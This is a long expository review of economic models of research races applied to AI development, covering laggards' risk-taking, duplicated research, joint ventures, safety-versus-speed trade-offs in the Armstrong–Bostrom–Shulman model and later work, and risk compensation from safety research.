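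Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) found in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* that the gap between the socially best and privately best levels of risk depends on skewness, which measures whether a distribution has a longer tail on one side. Klette and de Meza (1986) show in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* that if the distribution of invention times is symmetric, firms in a winner-take-all patent race never take less risk than is best for society and may take more.

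*Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) finds instead, in a later model, that competition leads to too little risk from society's standpoint. A small change to the example from 1987 shows how this could happen. If the winner can collect at most 5, however good its result, switching to the wide project raises firm 1's expected prize by only 0.11, while society still gains 0.22. The firm would then refuse a wide project that cost 0.15 more, although society would benefit from it.

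For AI, the size of this second effect depends on how much of a breakthrough's value its developer can collect. A system that speeds up medicine or science would probably benefit many people who never pay for it, and competitors would soon imitate it. Developers may therefore have too little reason to try for the most valuable breakthroughs. The main reason to think they gamble too much is the harm that failures could do to others, which none of these four papers covers.

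### Breakthroughs that come too early

Firms can gain at their rivals' expense, and this also affects the speed of research. Dasgupta and Maskin find that competing firms choose projects with higher expected results than is best for society once the cost of the projects is counted. If one firm has invested heavily and will probably do well, heavy investment by a second firm adds little for society but may still win the second firm the prize.

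Whitmeyer reaches a similar result for patent races without assuming a particular kind of research. Each firm can choose any distribution of discovery times, but distributions with earlier discoveries cost more. By any given date, a firm is at least as likely to have made the breakthrough under competition as under a planner who gives all firms the same distribution.

For example, one firm might make a discovery after five years that its rival would have made after six. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a prize of 100 is worth about 78 today if it comes after five years and about 74 if it comes after six. Society gains about 4 from having the discovery a year sooner, but the first firm collects 78, so it might spend 50 to finish first. "Too early" in this result means that the extra speed costs more than it is worth to society. The calculation leaves out any danger that the speed creates,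 which would make the loss larger.

### Working on the same idea

Competitors can also waste effort by choosing the same line of research. If two developers use the same method, they will probably succeed or fail together. The sociologist Robert Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin point out that counting multiples understates how often research is duplicated, because historians seldom record the teams that tried the same idea and failed.

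Suppose method A has a 50 percent chance of working and method B has a 30 percent chance, independently of A. If two developers use the same method, both succeed or both fail. A developer that succeeds alone earns 100, and if both succeed, each earns 50.

| | Both on A | One on A, one on B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 50% | 65% |
| Payoff to the developer that stays on A | 25 | 42.5 |
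| Payoff to the developer that could move to B | 25 | 22.5 |

If one developer moved from method A to method B, the chance that somebody succeeds would rise by 15 percentage points, but that developer's expected share of the prize would fall by 2.5 points. Its rival would gain because it would no longer have to share the prize when A works and B fails. Both developers therefore stay on A. A developer would move only if B had more than a one-in-three chance of working, but society would benefit from the move if B had any chance of working.

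Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation as such. Dasgupta and Maskin's 1987 result is consistent with this. They assume that unusual projects cost more, and firms then choose more similar projects than society would like, but this bias arises only when being different carries a disadvantage. If method B also worked half the time, a developer would switch to it because its own payoff would rise from 25 to 37.5. In AI, an unusual method would probably be at a disadvantage, because existing software, chips and staff experience suit the usual ones.

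Developers can avoid duplication by pooling their research. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) models two firms choosing among many projects, only one of which will lead to the innovation. Each firm has a limited budget and pays interest on anything it borrows. If each could afford to test 40 out of 100 equally likely projects, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding the right one if both tested the same 40, and an 80 percent chance if they coordinated to test different ones.

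In a joint venture both firms receive the innovation, so neither can use it to get ahead of the other, which weakens their reason to invest. Brunner and colleagues find that a joint venture makes innovation more likely if competition between the products is weak. If competition is stronger, a joint venture still makes innovation more likely when borrowing is expensive enough, because the money saved by not duplicating projects can pay for new ones. When competition is strong and borrowing is cheap, a joint venture may reduce the chance of innovation, although it saves the firms money.

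### Leaders and laggards in a long race

The race between the leader and the laggard earlier in this section had only one round. In a longer race, a developer that falls behind can recover, so it has to weigh each gamble against its later chances to catch up. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studies a race without a fixed end and gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* studies a two-stage race and also finds that the laggard is more likely to take the riskier path.

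In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, Cabral and Anderson model two players who can change how much the gap between them varies, but not its average movement. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when they are close together, so one soon gets well ahead. AI developers in a close race may therefore take risks even if neither is desperate.

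#### Copying the laggard

Laggards can also increase the variance of the gap by doing something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that have fixed research budgets and choose between two paths in each period. If they choose the same path, both move up one step or both stay where they are, whereas on different paths they succeed or fail independently.

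If both developers take the same path, the gap between them cannot change, so the leader wants to copy the laggard and the laggard wants to differ from the leader. Suppose the laggard is one step behind with one period left, and the leader follows a path with a 50 percent chance of success. If the laggard took the same path, it would certainly stay behind. If it took a different path with only a 40 percent chance of success, it would catch up 20 percent of the time, when it succeeds and the leader fails (0.4 × 0.5).

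Since each firm chooses without seeing the other's choice, both have to be unpredictable. If the paths are equally good, each firm takes each path half the time. If one is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The laggard accepts a lower chance of progress to differ from the leader, so on average it falls further behind. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it.

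Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leader does best to follow the other boat's moves. With more than two boats, the leader cannot follow them all. Frontier AI has several competitors, and a leader could copy only some of their experiments, so the result for two firms is at best a rough guide to frontier AI.

#### The Hail Mary pass

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, models a race that a player can leave. Two players each pay a running cost, and whoever is ahead wins the prize at a constant rate. A player can make safe progress at a fixed speed or take a risky move whose progress varies. The title comes from American football, where a team losing near the end of a game may throw a long pass with little chance of success.

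The follower always takes the risky move, however poor the average return, until it is far enough behind to give up. In the basic version of the model, only the player in front can win, and the gap would never close if both players made safe progress. A follower that played safe would therefore be paying its running costs for nothing. It stays in the race longer when the prize is bigger or the running cost is lower.

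The leader's choice depends on the extra average progress that the risky move brings, π, and on its standard deviation, σ. If π is zero or negative, the leader always plays safe. If π/σ is above a certain limit, the risky move is a good investment and both players always take it. The limit is

(√(r + λ)/2) × f(φ)

- r is the discount rate.
- λ is the rate at which the player in front wins the prize.
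- φ is λ times the prize, divided by the running cost.
- f is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as φ rises from 1.

When its lead is between zero and this limit, the leader plays safe if the lead is small but takes the risky move if the follower is close to giving up. Liu calls the motive for taking the risk pre-emptive. One lucky step could drive the follower out and guarantee the leader the prize, while a bad step would do little harm because the lead is already large.

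With a discount rate of 5 percent, a rate of winning of 20 percent a year and a prize worth ten years of running costs, the limit is about 0.17. Consider a risky move whose standard deviation over a year equals a year of safe progress. If it raised average progress by 10 percent, it would not be worth taking without an opponent, and the leader would take it only when the follower was close to giving up. If it raised average progress by 20 percent, the leader would take it at any lead. A leader may therefore gamble either because the move is worthwhile in itself or because it wants to push a weak rival into giving up.

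Long shots can also keep followers competing. In Liu's model, if the risky move becomes useless, the follower gives up as soon as it falls slightly behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds the same when a firm that is behind cannot overtake. Under some conditions, even a tiny head start then drives the other firms out. A rule that stopped laggards from attempting long shots might therefore leave the leader without competitors, which would concern anyone worried about one developer gaining too much power.

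### A smaller gap between first and second

The laggard's incentive to gamble depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. In the example with a leader at 60 and a laggard at 50, the long shot raises the laggard's chance of winning by about 23.5 percentage points and has a 6.7 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard would lose 100 in a disaster, the expected loss is 6.7. When winning is worth 100 more than losing the race, the expected gain is 23.5, so the laggard gambles. When winning is worth only 20 more, the expected gain is 4.7, so the laggard chooses the steady programme. The laggard does equally well with either programme when winning is worth about 28 more.

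A smaller gap between prizes may also reduce the quality of the research. Whitmeyer studies contests in which players can choose any distribution of performance, at a cost. For a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make performance better on average but riskier. In the simplest case, three players have costs proportional to performance. Replacing prizes of 60 and 40 with a single prize of 100 leaves average performance unchanged but raises the standard deviation from about half the average to about nine-tenths of it. If each further improvement costs less than the last, the average rises too.

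Liu also considers how to divide a fixed budget between the winner and the loser, and finds that giving everything to the winner is best only when the budget is small. Here "best" means getting the most out of the contestants, without counting harm to outsiders. The case for a second prize is stronger if failures can hurt outsiders.

Governments and customers influence the gap between the rewards for first and second place in AI development. For example, a large customer that buys from several developers makes second place more valuable, whereas an exclusive contract makes first place more valuable. The present market is some way from winner-take-all, since Anthropic and OpenAI both expect revenue in the tens of billions of dollars this year. But developers may still act as if it were winner-take-all if they believe that the first to build a much more powerful system will keep its lead permanently.

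### Quick lines and crowded lines

Competition can also draw developers away from valuable research that takes a long time. Suppose success on a line of research arrives at a constant rate λ and is worth V. The developer discounts the future at a rate r, and a rival may win first at a rate μ, which ends the race. The line is then worth

λV/(r + λ + μ)

A developer that might lose the prize to a rival at any moment acts as if it were much more impatient, because μ, the rate at which the rival wins, is added to its discount rate. This reduces the value of slow lines of research the most.

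For example, a quick line might take one year on average and be worth 100, while a slow line takes five years on average and is worth 170. With a discount rate of 5 percent, their present values to a developer are:

| Developer's own line | No rival | Rival on the quick line | Rival on the slow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 95 | 49 | 80 |
| Slow | 136 | 27 | 76 |

A lone developer would choose the slow line. With a rival, it would choose the quick line whatever the rival did. Both developers therefore work on the quick line, with a combined expected value of about 98, compared with 151 if both had worked on the slow line.

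Even without a race, a developer may neglect the slow line if others capture much of its value. If the developer could collect only half of the 170, the slow line would be worth 68 to it, less than the 95 from the quick line. Basic research often has this problem, because the most valuable uses of an idea may come later and from other people.

The example assumes that the first success of either kind ends the race. If the loser can keep working, or the winner can start on the slow line afterwards, the race only delays the slow line. That does limited harm for most products, but it would do more if the slow line were a safety method that people needed before the quick line produced a dangerous system.

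Crowding is a separate problem that can arise even when all lines are equally fast. Suppose two lines are certain to succeed, one worth 150 and the other 60. If two developers pursue the first line, each has an even chance of the prize and so expects 75, which is more than either would get by switching. Society gets 150 instead of the 210 it would get if they split up. If a third developer joined the first line, each would expect 50, and one would leave. Valuable lines therefore attract developers until the expected share falls to about the value of the next-best line, long after additional developers have stopped adding anything.

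### What carries over to AI research

The incentive for laggards to take risks should also apply to AI wherever rank matters, since it depends only on a developer expecting to lose if it does the same as the leader. But AI laggards can also copy what worked for the leaders, an option that most of these models leave out. Sometimes they only need to learn that something is possible. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor according to which perhaps 25 organisations could have made one by the end of 1947 if they had known it was possible. A laggard that can easily catch up by imitation has less need to take risks, at least until it has caught up.

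Another assumption, that society can use the best result and ignore the others, often fails for AI. As with a lone developer's long shots, it is reasonable for ideas tested in a laboratory but not for released systems. Competition may therefore produce variety that is useful in experiments but dangerous in released products.

#### Safety research that rivals share

Some safety research produces methods that any developer can use once somebody publishes them. If researchers can tell which method is best, everyone can adopt it, so the assumption that only the best result counts is close to right for such work. Society should then want a wide range of long shots. But a published method improves both the leader's and the laggard's systems, so it does not change their rank, and neither has a competitive reason to fund it.

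Developers may fund too little of the safety research that benefits them all. If a project costs 30 and is worth 20 to each of five developers, it is worth 100 to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Competition for rank makes this worse, because the same 30 could pay for capability research that helps only the developer that funds it. Safety work that customers will pay for, such as making a system more reliable, can improve a developer's rank, so developers have more reason to fund it and less reason to publish it.

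The theory of joint ventures suggests that safety research is a good candidate for pooling when everyone would publish the resulting methods anyway. The main drawback of a joint venture is that firms lose the chance to get ahead through innovation, and published methods offer no such chance. Pooling would also let developers divide the possible methods among themselves. Brunner and colleagues note that the limited budget in their model can stand for researchers' time or laboratory capacity, which are also scarce at AI developers. However, a joint venture removes duplication only by coordinating what its members study, and if the coordinators share a mistaken assumption, the pooled research may be less varied than separate programmes would have been.

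Researchers outside companies also compete for a winner-take-all reward, because credit goes to whoever is first. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics work on projects that are far too similar, and their argument seems to apply to academics who work on AI safety too. Credit for being first does not encourage variety, so a funder that wants it may have to pay extra for unusual approaches or reward careful work that fails.

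Rival firms may keep results secret even when sharing them would benefit both. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution, which earns an immediate reward but lets its rival start on the second stage, or keep it secret and continue alone. In equilibrium, firms disclose early successes and hide later ones, because a firm that succeeds late expects its rival to give up soon and waits for that to happen. A firm that has gone long enough without success does give up, partly because it has heard of no success elsewhere.

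When research is expensive and the first stage is probably solvable, one firm working alone can be more likely to complete the project than two competitors, because each competitor gives up too soon for fear of being behind. Some safety research also has an uncertain first step that later work depends on. If a developer kept its success at that step secret, others might abandon a line of research that it had already shown to work.

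## Trading safety for speed to finish first

Rivalry also affects how much safety work a developer gives up to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this choice with a small mathematical model that many later papers build on.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

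score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so only the winner's safety level affects the danger. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that builds a successful AI
- 1 − e for a team whose rival builds one
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

The number e is called *enmity* and measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses W, the winner's advantage, in the same role. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to firms and suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first brings only a modest advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

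### How careful the leader can be

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap of Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give the laggard a payoff of about s − Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

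s − Δ > s × (1 − e)

which is the same as s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without provoking the laggard, but no further:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At half enmity, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7 instead, the laggard would overtake it, because overtaking would give the laggard a payoff of about 0.4 and letting the leader win would give it 0.35. When enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

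The laggard never wins in this version of the race. The leader cuts its precautions only because the laggard would otherwise cut its own and get ahead.

### More teams and more information

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A team that drops all its precautions gains only one point, so capability matters more than precautions when μ is large. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), so the race is closer when there are more teams. When μ is 1, the average gap is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five.

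The teams may also know less than this. If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

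s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses

s = x/(e × (n − 1) + 1)

again up to a limit of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capability range μ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
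| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest in every case when teams don't know their own capabilities, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. Once teams know their own capabilities, knowing each other's as well makes the race safer in the rows with half enmity, but more dangerous for two teams with a wide range of capabilities and full enmity.

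Adding teams raises the danger in every row of the table, but it can lower the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely. In that case the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They also suggest directing research towards approaches where skipping precautions brings little advantage. The percentages depend on the assumed spread of capabilities, so they are useful for comparing conditions but not as forecasts.

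### When a small lead does not decide the race

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by only a millionth of a point. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this rule is much of the reason teams give up safety. When two teams are equal, either can go from certainly losing to certainly winning by giving up a tiny amount of safety. The other then does the same, and they continue until there is little safety left. If a tiny cut in safety raised the chance of winning only slightly, each team would have to weigh a small gain against a small added risk, and the risk might outweigh the gain.

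Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the cliff with a slope. They model two states that race to build a dangerous military technology, with the same scores and payoffs as before, but the chance that state 1 wins is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead))

The lead is state 1's score minus state 2's, and e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. The *decisiveness* of the race, m, is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning regardless of the lead. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

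The effect is easiest to calculate for two equally capable developers that know they are equal. If one lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × m/4. Winning instead of its rival is worth safety × enmity, so the gain is ε × m/4 × safety × enmity. The loss is ε/2, since the developer wins half the time and is then more likely to cause a disaster. These balance at

safety = 2/(m × enmity)

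or at complete safety if the result is above 1.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety at full enmity | Safety at half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even developers that would hate to lose can be completely safe if cutting corners does little to help them win. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is less decisive when nobody knows how to build the technology, and more decisive when the technology improves on something that already exists. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was putting enormous resources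 into finishing first. It went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but the war also became much more threatening to the United States in those years, which would have raised enmity too.

#### When to move effort from safety to speed

The LessWrong post gives a rule for smooth races. A developer should move effort from safety to capability only if

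(relative fall in its chance of a safe result)/(relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

The relative loss is 1 − (1 − enmity) × (rival's safety/own safety). Suppose two developers each have a safety level of 0.8, an even chance of winning and an enmity of 0.5, so the relative loss is 0.5. Skipping some tests would lower one developer's safety to 0.76, a fall of 5 percent. If this raised its chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, a rise of 4 percent, the ratio of the fall in safety to the rise in the chance of winning would be 1.25. This is above the relative loss, so the developer should keep the tests. If skipping them raised the chance to 60 percent, a rise of 20 percent, the ratio would be 0.25, which is below the relative loss, so the developer should skip them.

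A rival's caution can remove the reason to race. If a developer's safety is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.9, the relative loss at half enmity is negative, so the developer would do better to let the rival win. It should make its own system safer even if that means losing the lead.

A reckless rival poses a harder problem. The post considers a developer that cares only about safety, not about who wins, and is safer than its rival but less likely to finish first. As the developer moves effort to speed, its chance of winning rises steadily towards one half and its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. After a reader's correction to the arithmetic, the post concludes that the developer should speed up only if its chance of winning is below 25 percent, and stop when it reaches 25 percent. This threshold is the same however reckless the rival is. A more reckless rival makes winning more valuable,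 but copying it also sacrifices more safety, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, argued in a comment that real races mostly have no cliff, where falling slightly behind means losing everything, because developers don't know who will win and one that comes second can still earn a great deal. Another reader replied that the pressure to trade safety for speed comes from a long series of small rewards. A company that shows a slightly stronger model gets more money and staff for the next one, so it has a reason to favour capability at every step. Developers can therefore still neglect safety in a race without a cliff, if their chances improve steeply with speed or the small rewards continue for a long time.

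Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms launch too early when the first to market gains a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, and then too few of them launch.

### What rivals know about each other

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. If two rivals learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from cutting precautions, and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing. If they find that they are close, both may cut precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private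 knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that level, public knowledge makes the race safer, contrary to the 2013 model's warning about information, and many races fall in this range.

They use the Cold War to illustrate both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With accurate information, the Americans would have known that they had no need to hurry. Also in 1957, the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed everyone that the two countries were close in space technology. The United States sped up its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later, after one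 failed attempt.

These cases show that both effects are possible, but not how common each is. The missile case also involved a bluff as well as secrecy, and the model doesn't include lying by rivals. For AI developers, the case suggests that exaggerated claims about progress may do harm by making a rival believe that it is behind, and by making everybody believe that a small extra effort will decide the race.

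The race becomes even more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. When neither rival knows its own or the other's capabilities and enmity is full, each chooses half as much safety if both contribute equally to the danger as it would if only the winner did. This is because each rival's precautions then bring it only half the benefit but slow it down just as much.

### Racing for something with negative expected value

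*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

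If n equal firms race, V is the value of winning safely, D is what every firm loses from doom and d is the chance of doom once somebody reaches AGI, then each firm's expected payoff from AGI is

(1 − d) × V/n − d × D

This is negative when

d/(1 − d) > V/(n × D)

More firms make this more likely in two ways, because each has a smaller chance of the prize and competition raises d.

A simple example, which is not from their paper, shows how firms can end up there. Let V and D both be 100. A firm's chance of coming first is its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe is the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. If the firms don't care when AGI arrives, their equilibrium choices are:

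| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of doom | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 |

The critical number of firms is three, and with five, all of them would be better off if AGI never arrived. But a firm that left the race would still suffer from doom and have no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff would fall from −14 to about −27. Wioletta Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. This incentive could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing heavily in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

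#### Why extra resources can help or hurt

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical number of firms and lowers it on the other. The example shows a possible reason if firms also care about when AGI arrives, because spending on speed then improves a firm's own chance of winning and brings AGI forward for everyone. The earlier date is another reason to hurry below the critical number, where AGI has a positive expected value, and a reason to hold back above it.

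Extra resources weaken both of these reasons. If firms expect AGI in ten years, working 10 percent faster saves about 11 months. If greater resources have already cut the wait to five years, the same speedup saves less than six months. When there are few firms, this smaller effect on the date gives them less reason to hurry, so they spend a larger share of their budgets on safety. Many firms instead have less reason to hold back, so they spend a larger share on speed.

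Suppose the firms discount the future at 5 percent a year, and a firm spending its whole budget on speed would reach AGI at a rate of 10 percent a year. Multiplying every budget by ten then lowers the chance of doom from about 23 to 21 percent with two firms, but raises it from about 27 to 28 percent with five. A tax on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms slightly more dangerous, although it would also delay AGI. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they can afford both safety and capability.

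UChicago Harris reports that, in the same model, if a firm can convincingly promise to develop more slowly and carefully, its competitors should slow down too. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Both effects depend on rivals believing the promise, since a firm that secretly kept its speed would gain an advantage when the others slowed down.

### Why rivals may end up equally careless

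Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, every developer completes a product and chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but if any developer loosens them beyond an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

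A developer that is stricter than the loosest one weakens its product without making anybody safer. It does better to loosen its restrictions to match the loosest developer's. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others, and the most reckless developer determines what that level can be.

Let x be how loose a developer's restrictions are. Its chance of winning is x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all developers, so α measures how steeply the contest rewards strength. At α = 3, being 10 percent looser than a single rival gives odds of 1.3 to 1, and at α = 30 it gives odds of about 17 to 1. A catastrophe costs each developer 1, and π is what winning is worth to the most reckless of the N developers. A shared level of restrictions can hold only if

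α × ((N − 1)/N²) × π/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

where ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when a developer loosens its restrictions by 1 percent. The left side is the temptation to go further and the right side is the danger of doing so. If the contest is steep enough, no restrained level can hold, however little the prize is worth compared with survival.

The condition covers only small departures from the shared level. With several developers, one can gain from a large departure even when it wouldn't gain from a small one, so the table uses Polborn's exact condition, which covers departures of any size. The table shows the lowest chance of catastrophe that can be an equilibrium if risk rises in proportion to x and the most reckless developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

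| Developers | Gentle contest (α = 3) | Steep contest (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These are the best cases, because having no restrictions is always an equilibrium too. If everyone else has dropped their restrictions, a developer gains nothing by keeping its own. Polborn suggests that developers would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, but that requires some trust.

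A single reckless developer can greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe. If two developers in the gentle contest both valued winning at a hundredth of their loss from a catastrophe, the risk could be as low as 0.7 percent. If one of them instead valued winning at a tenth of that loss, the lowest possible risk would be 6.7 percent, and the cautious developer would match its rival's restrictions.

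Two developers are the worst case in the table, while Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues usually find that more competitors mean more danger. The findings differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team's carelessness does harm only if it wins, so a team with many rivals risks less by cutting corners. In Polborn's model, the developer with the loosest restrictions endangers everyone whether it wins or not. Having more rivals makes it less likely that loosening its restrictions a little will win it the prize, but doesn't reduce its own loss from a catastrophe.

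Like the developers in Polborn's model, AI companies release competing systems at the same time, but he assumes that one unknown limit applies to all systems, so a second system with the same restrictions adds no danger. If systems could instead fail independently, ten systems with a 3.4 percent risk each would have about a 29 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. His result is a weak argument for having more developers, though it shows that reducing their number to two would not necessarily make a race safe.

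### What safety research is worth in a race

When safety slows development, a better safety method may not reduce risk, because developers can use it to go faster at the same risk instead of being safer at the same speed. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in a 2022 working paper on the trade-off between safety and performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces their model with a story in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government about it. A few years later, the systems in use may be as risky as before.

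Economists use the term *risk compensation* for people taking more risks when something becomes safer. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and there is especially strong evidence of a large effect among racing drivers in the American NASCAR series. More dangerous use can cancel some or all of a safety improvement, or even leave people less safe than before.

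In Polborn's model, developers can fully offset a safety discovery by loosening their restrictions. If risk is proportional to how loose the restrictions are, a discovery that halves the risk at every level leads developers to make their restrictions twice as loose. The chance of catastrophe then stays the same, as long as developers have room to loosen them that far.

To see when each kind of offset occurs, take two equal developers that gain only from winning safely. Let k be a system's performance, and let the chance of winning follow Polborn's rule with k in place of x. Let d be the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster, and let E be the percentage by which d rises when performance rises by 1 percent. At equal performance, 1 percent more performance raises the chance of winning by α/2 percent and lowers the chance of a safe result by E × d/(1 − d) percent. Setting these equal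 gives

d/(1 − d) = α/(2 × E)

This equation doesn't include the size of the risk at any given performance level. A method that halves risk at every level can therefore change the final risk only if it moves developers to a performance level where E is different.

Suppose α is 1 and E is 2, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A new safety method would cut that chance to 10 percent if the developers kept performance the same, but they will raise performance instead.

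| At the new, higher performance | Final chance of disaster | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises more steeply (E = 3) | 14% | Partial |
| Risk rises as steeply as before (E = 2) | 20% | Full |
| Risk rises less steeply (E = 1) | 33% | More than full |

The offset is partial if each further improvement in performance is more dangerous, in percentage terms, than the last. It is more than complete if the danger levels off, because developers then have less reason to stop once they have gone a little further. If developers cannot raise performance, for instance because their chips are at their limit or a law caps performance, there is no offset and the risk stays at 10 percent.

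Even when the offset is full, the research gives the world better systems for the same risk. That may be a good result for a method that makes customer service more reliable, but it is a poor one for work meant to prevent extinction. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without attention to how people deploy and govern it, but that such research can still reduce risk in at least three other ways.

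Paying developers to be careful has similar problems. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers reliably makes the race safer only if they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. Requiring safety spending helps more, but a race can undo much of the benefit. In Gan's scenario, racing developers that devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Making all of them devote 25 percent lowers this chance to about 54 percent. A rule that slows capability research for all of them lowers it to about 4 percent, because it gives safety research more time before systems become dangerous.

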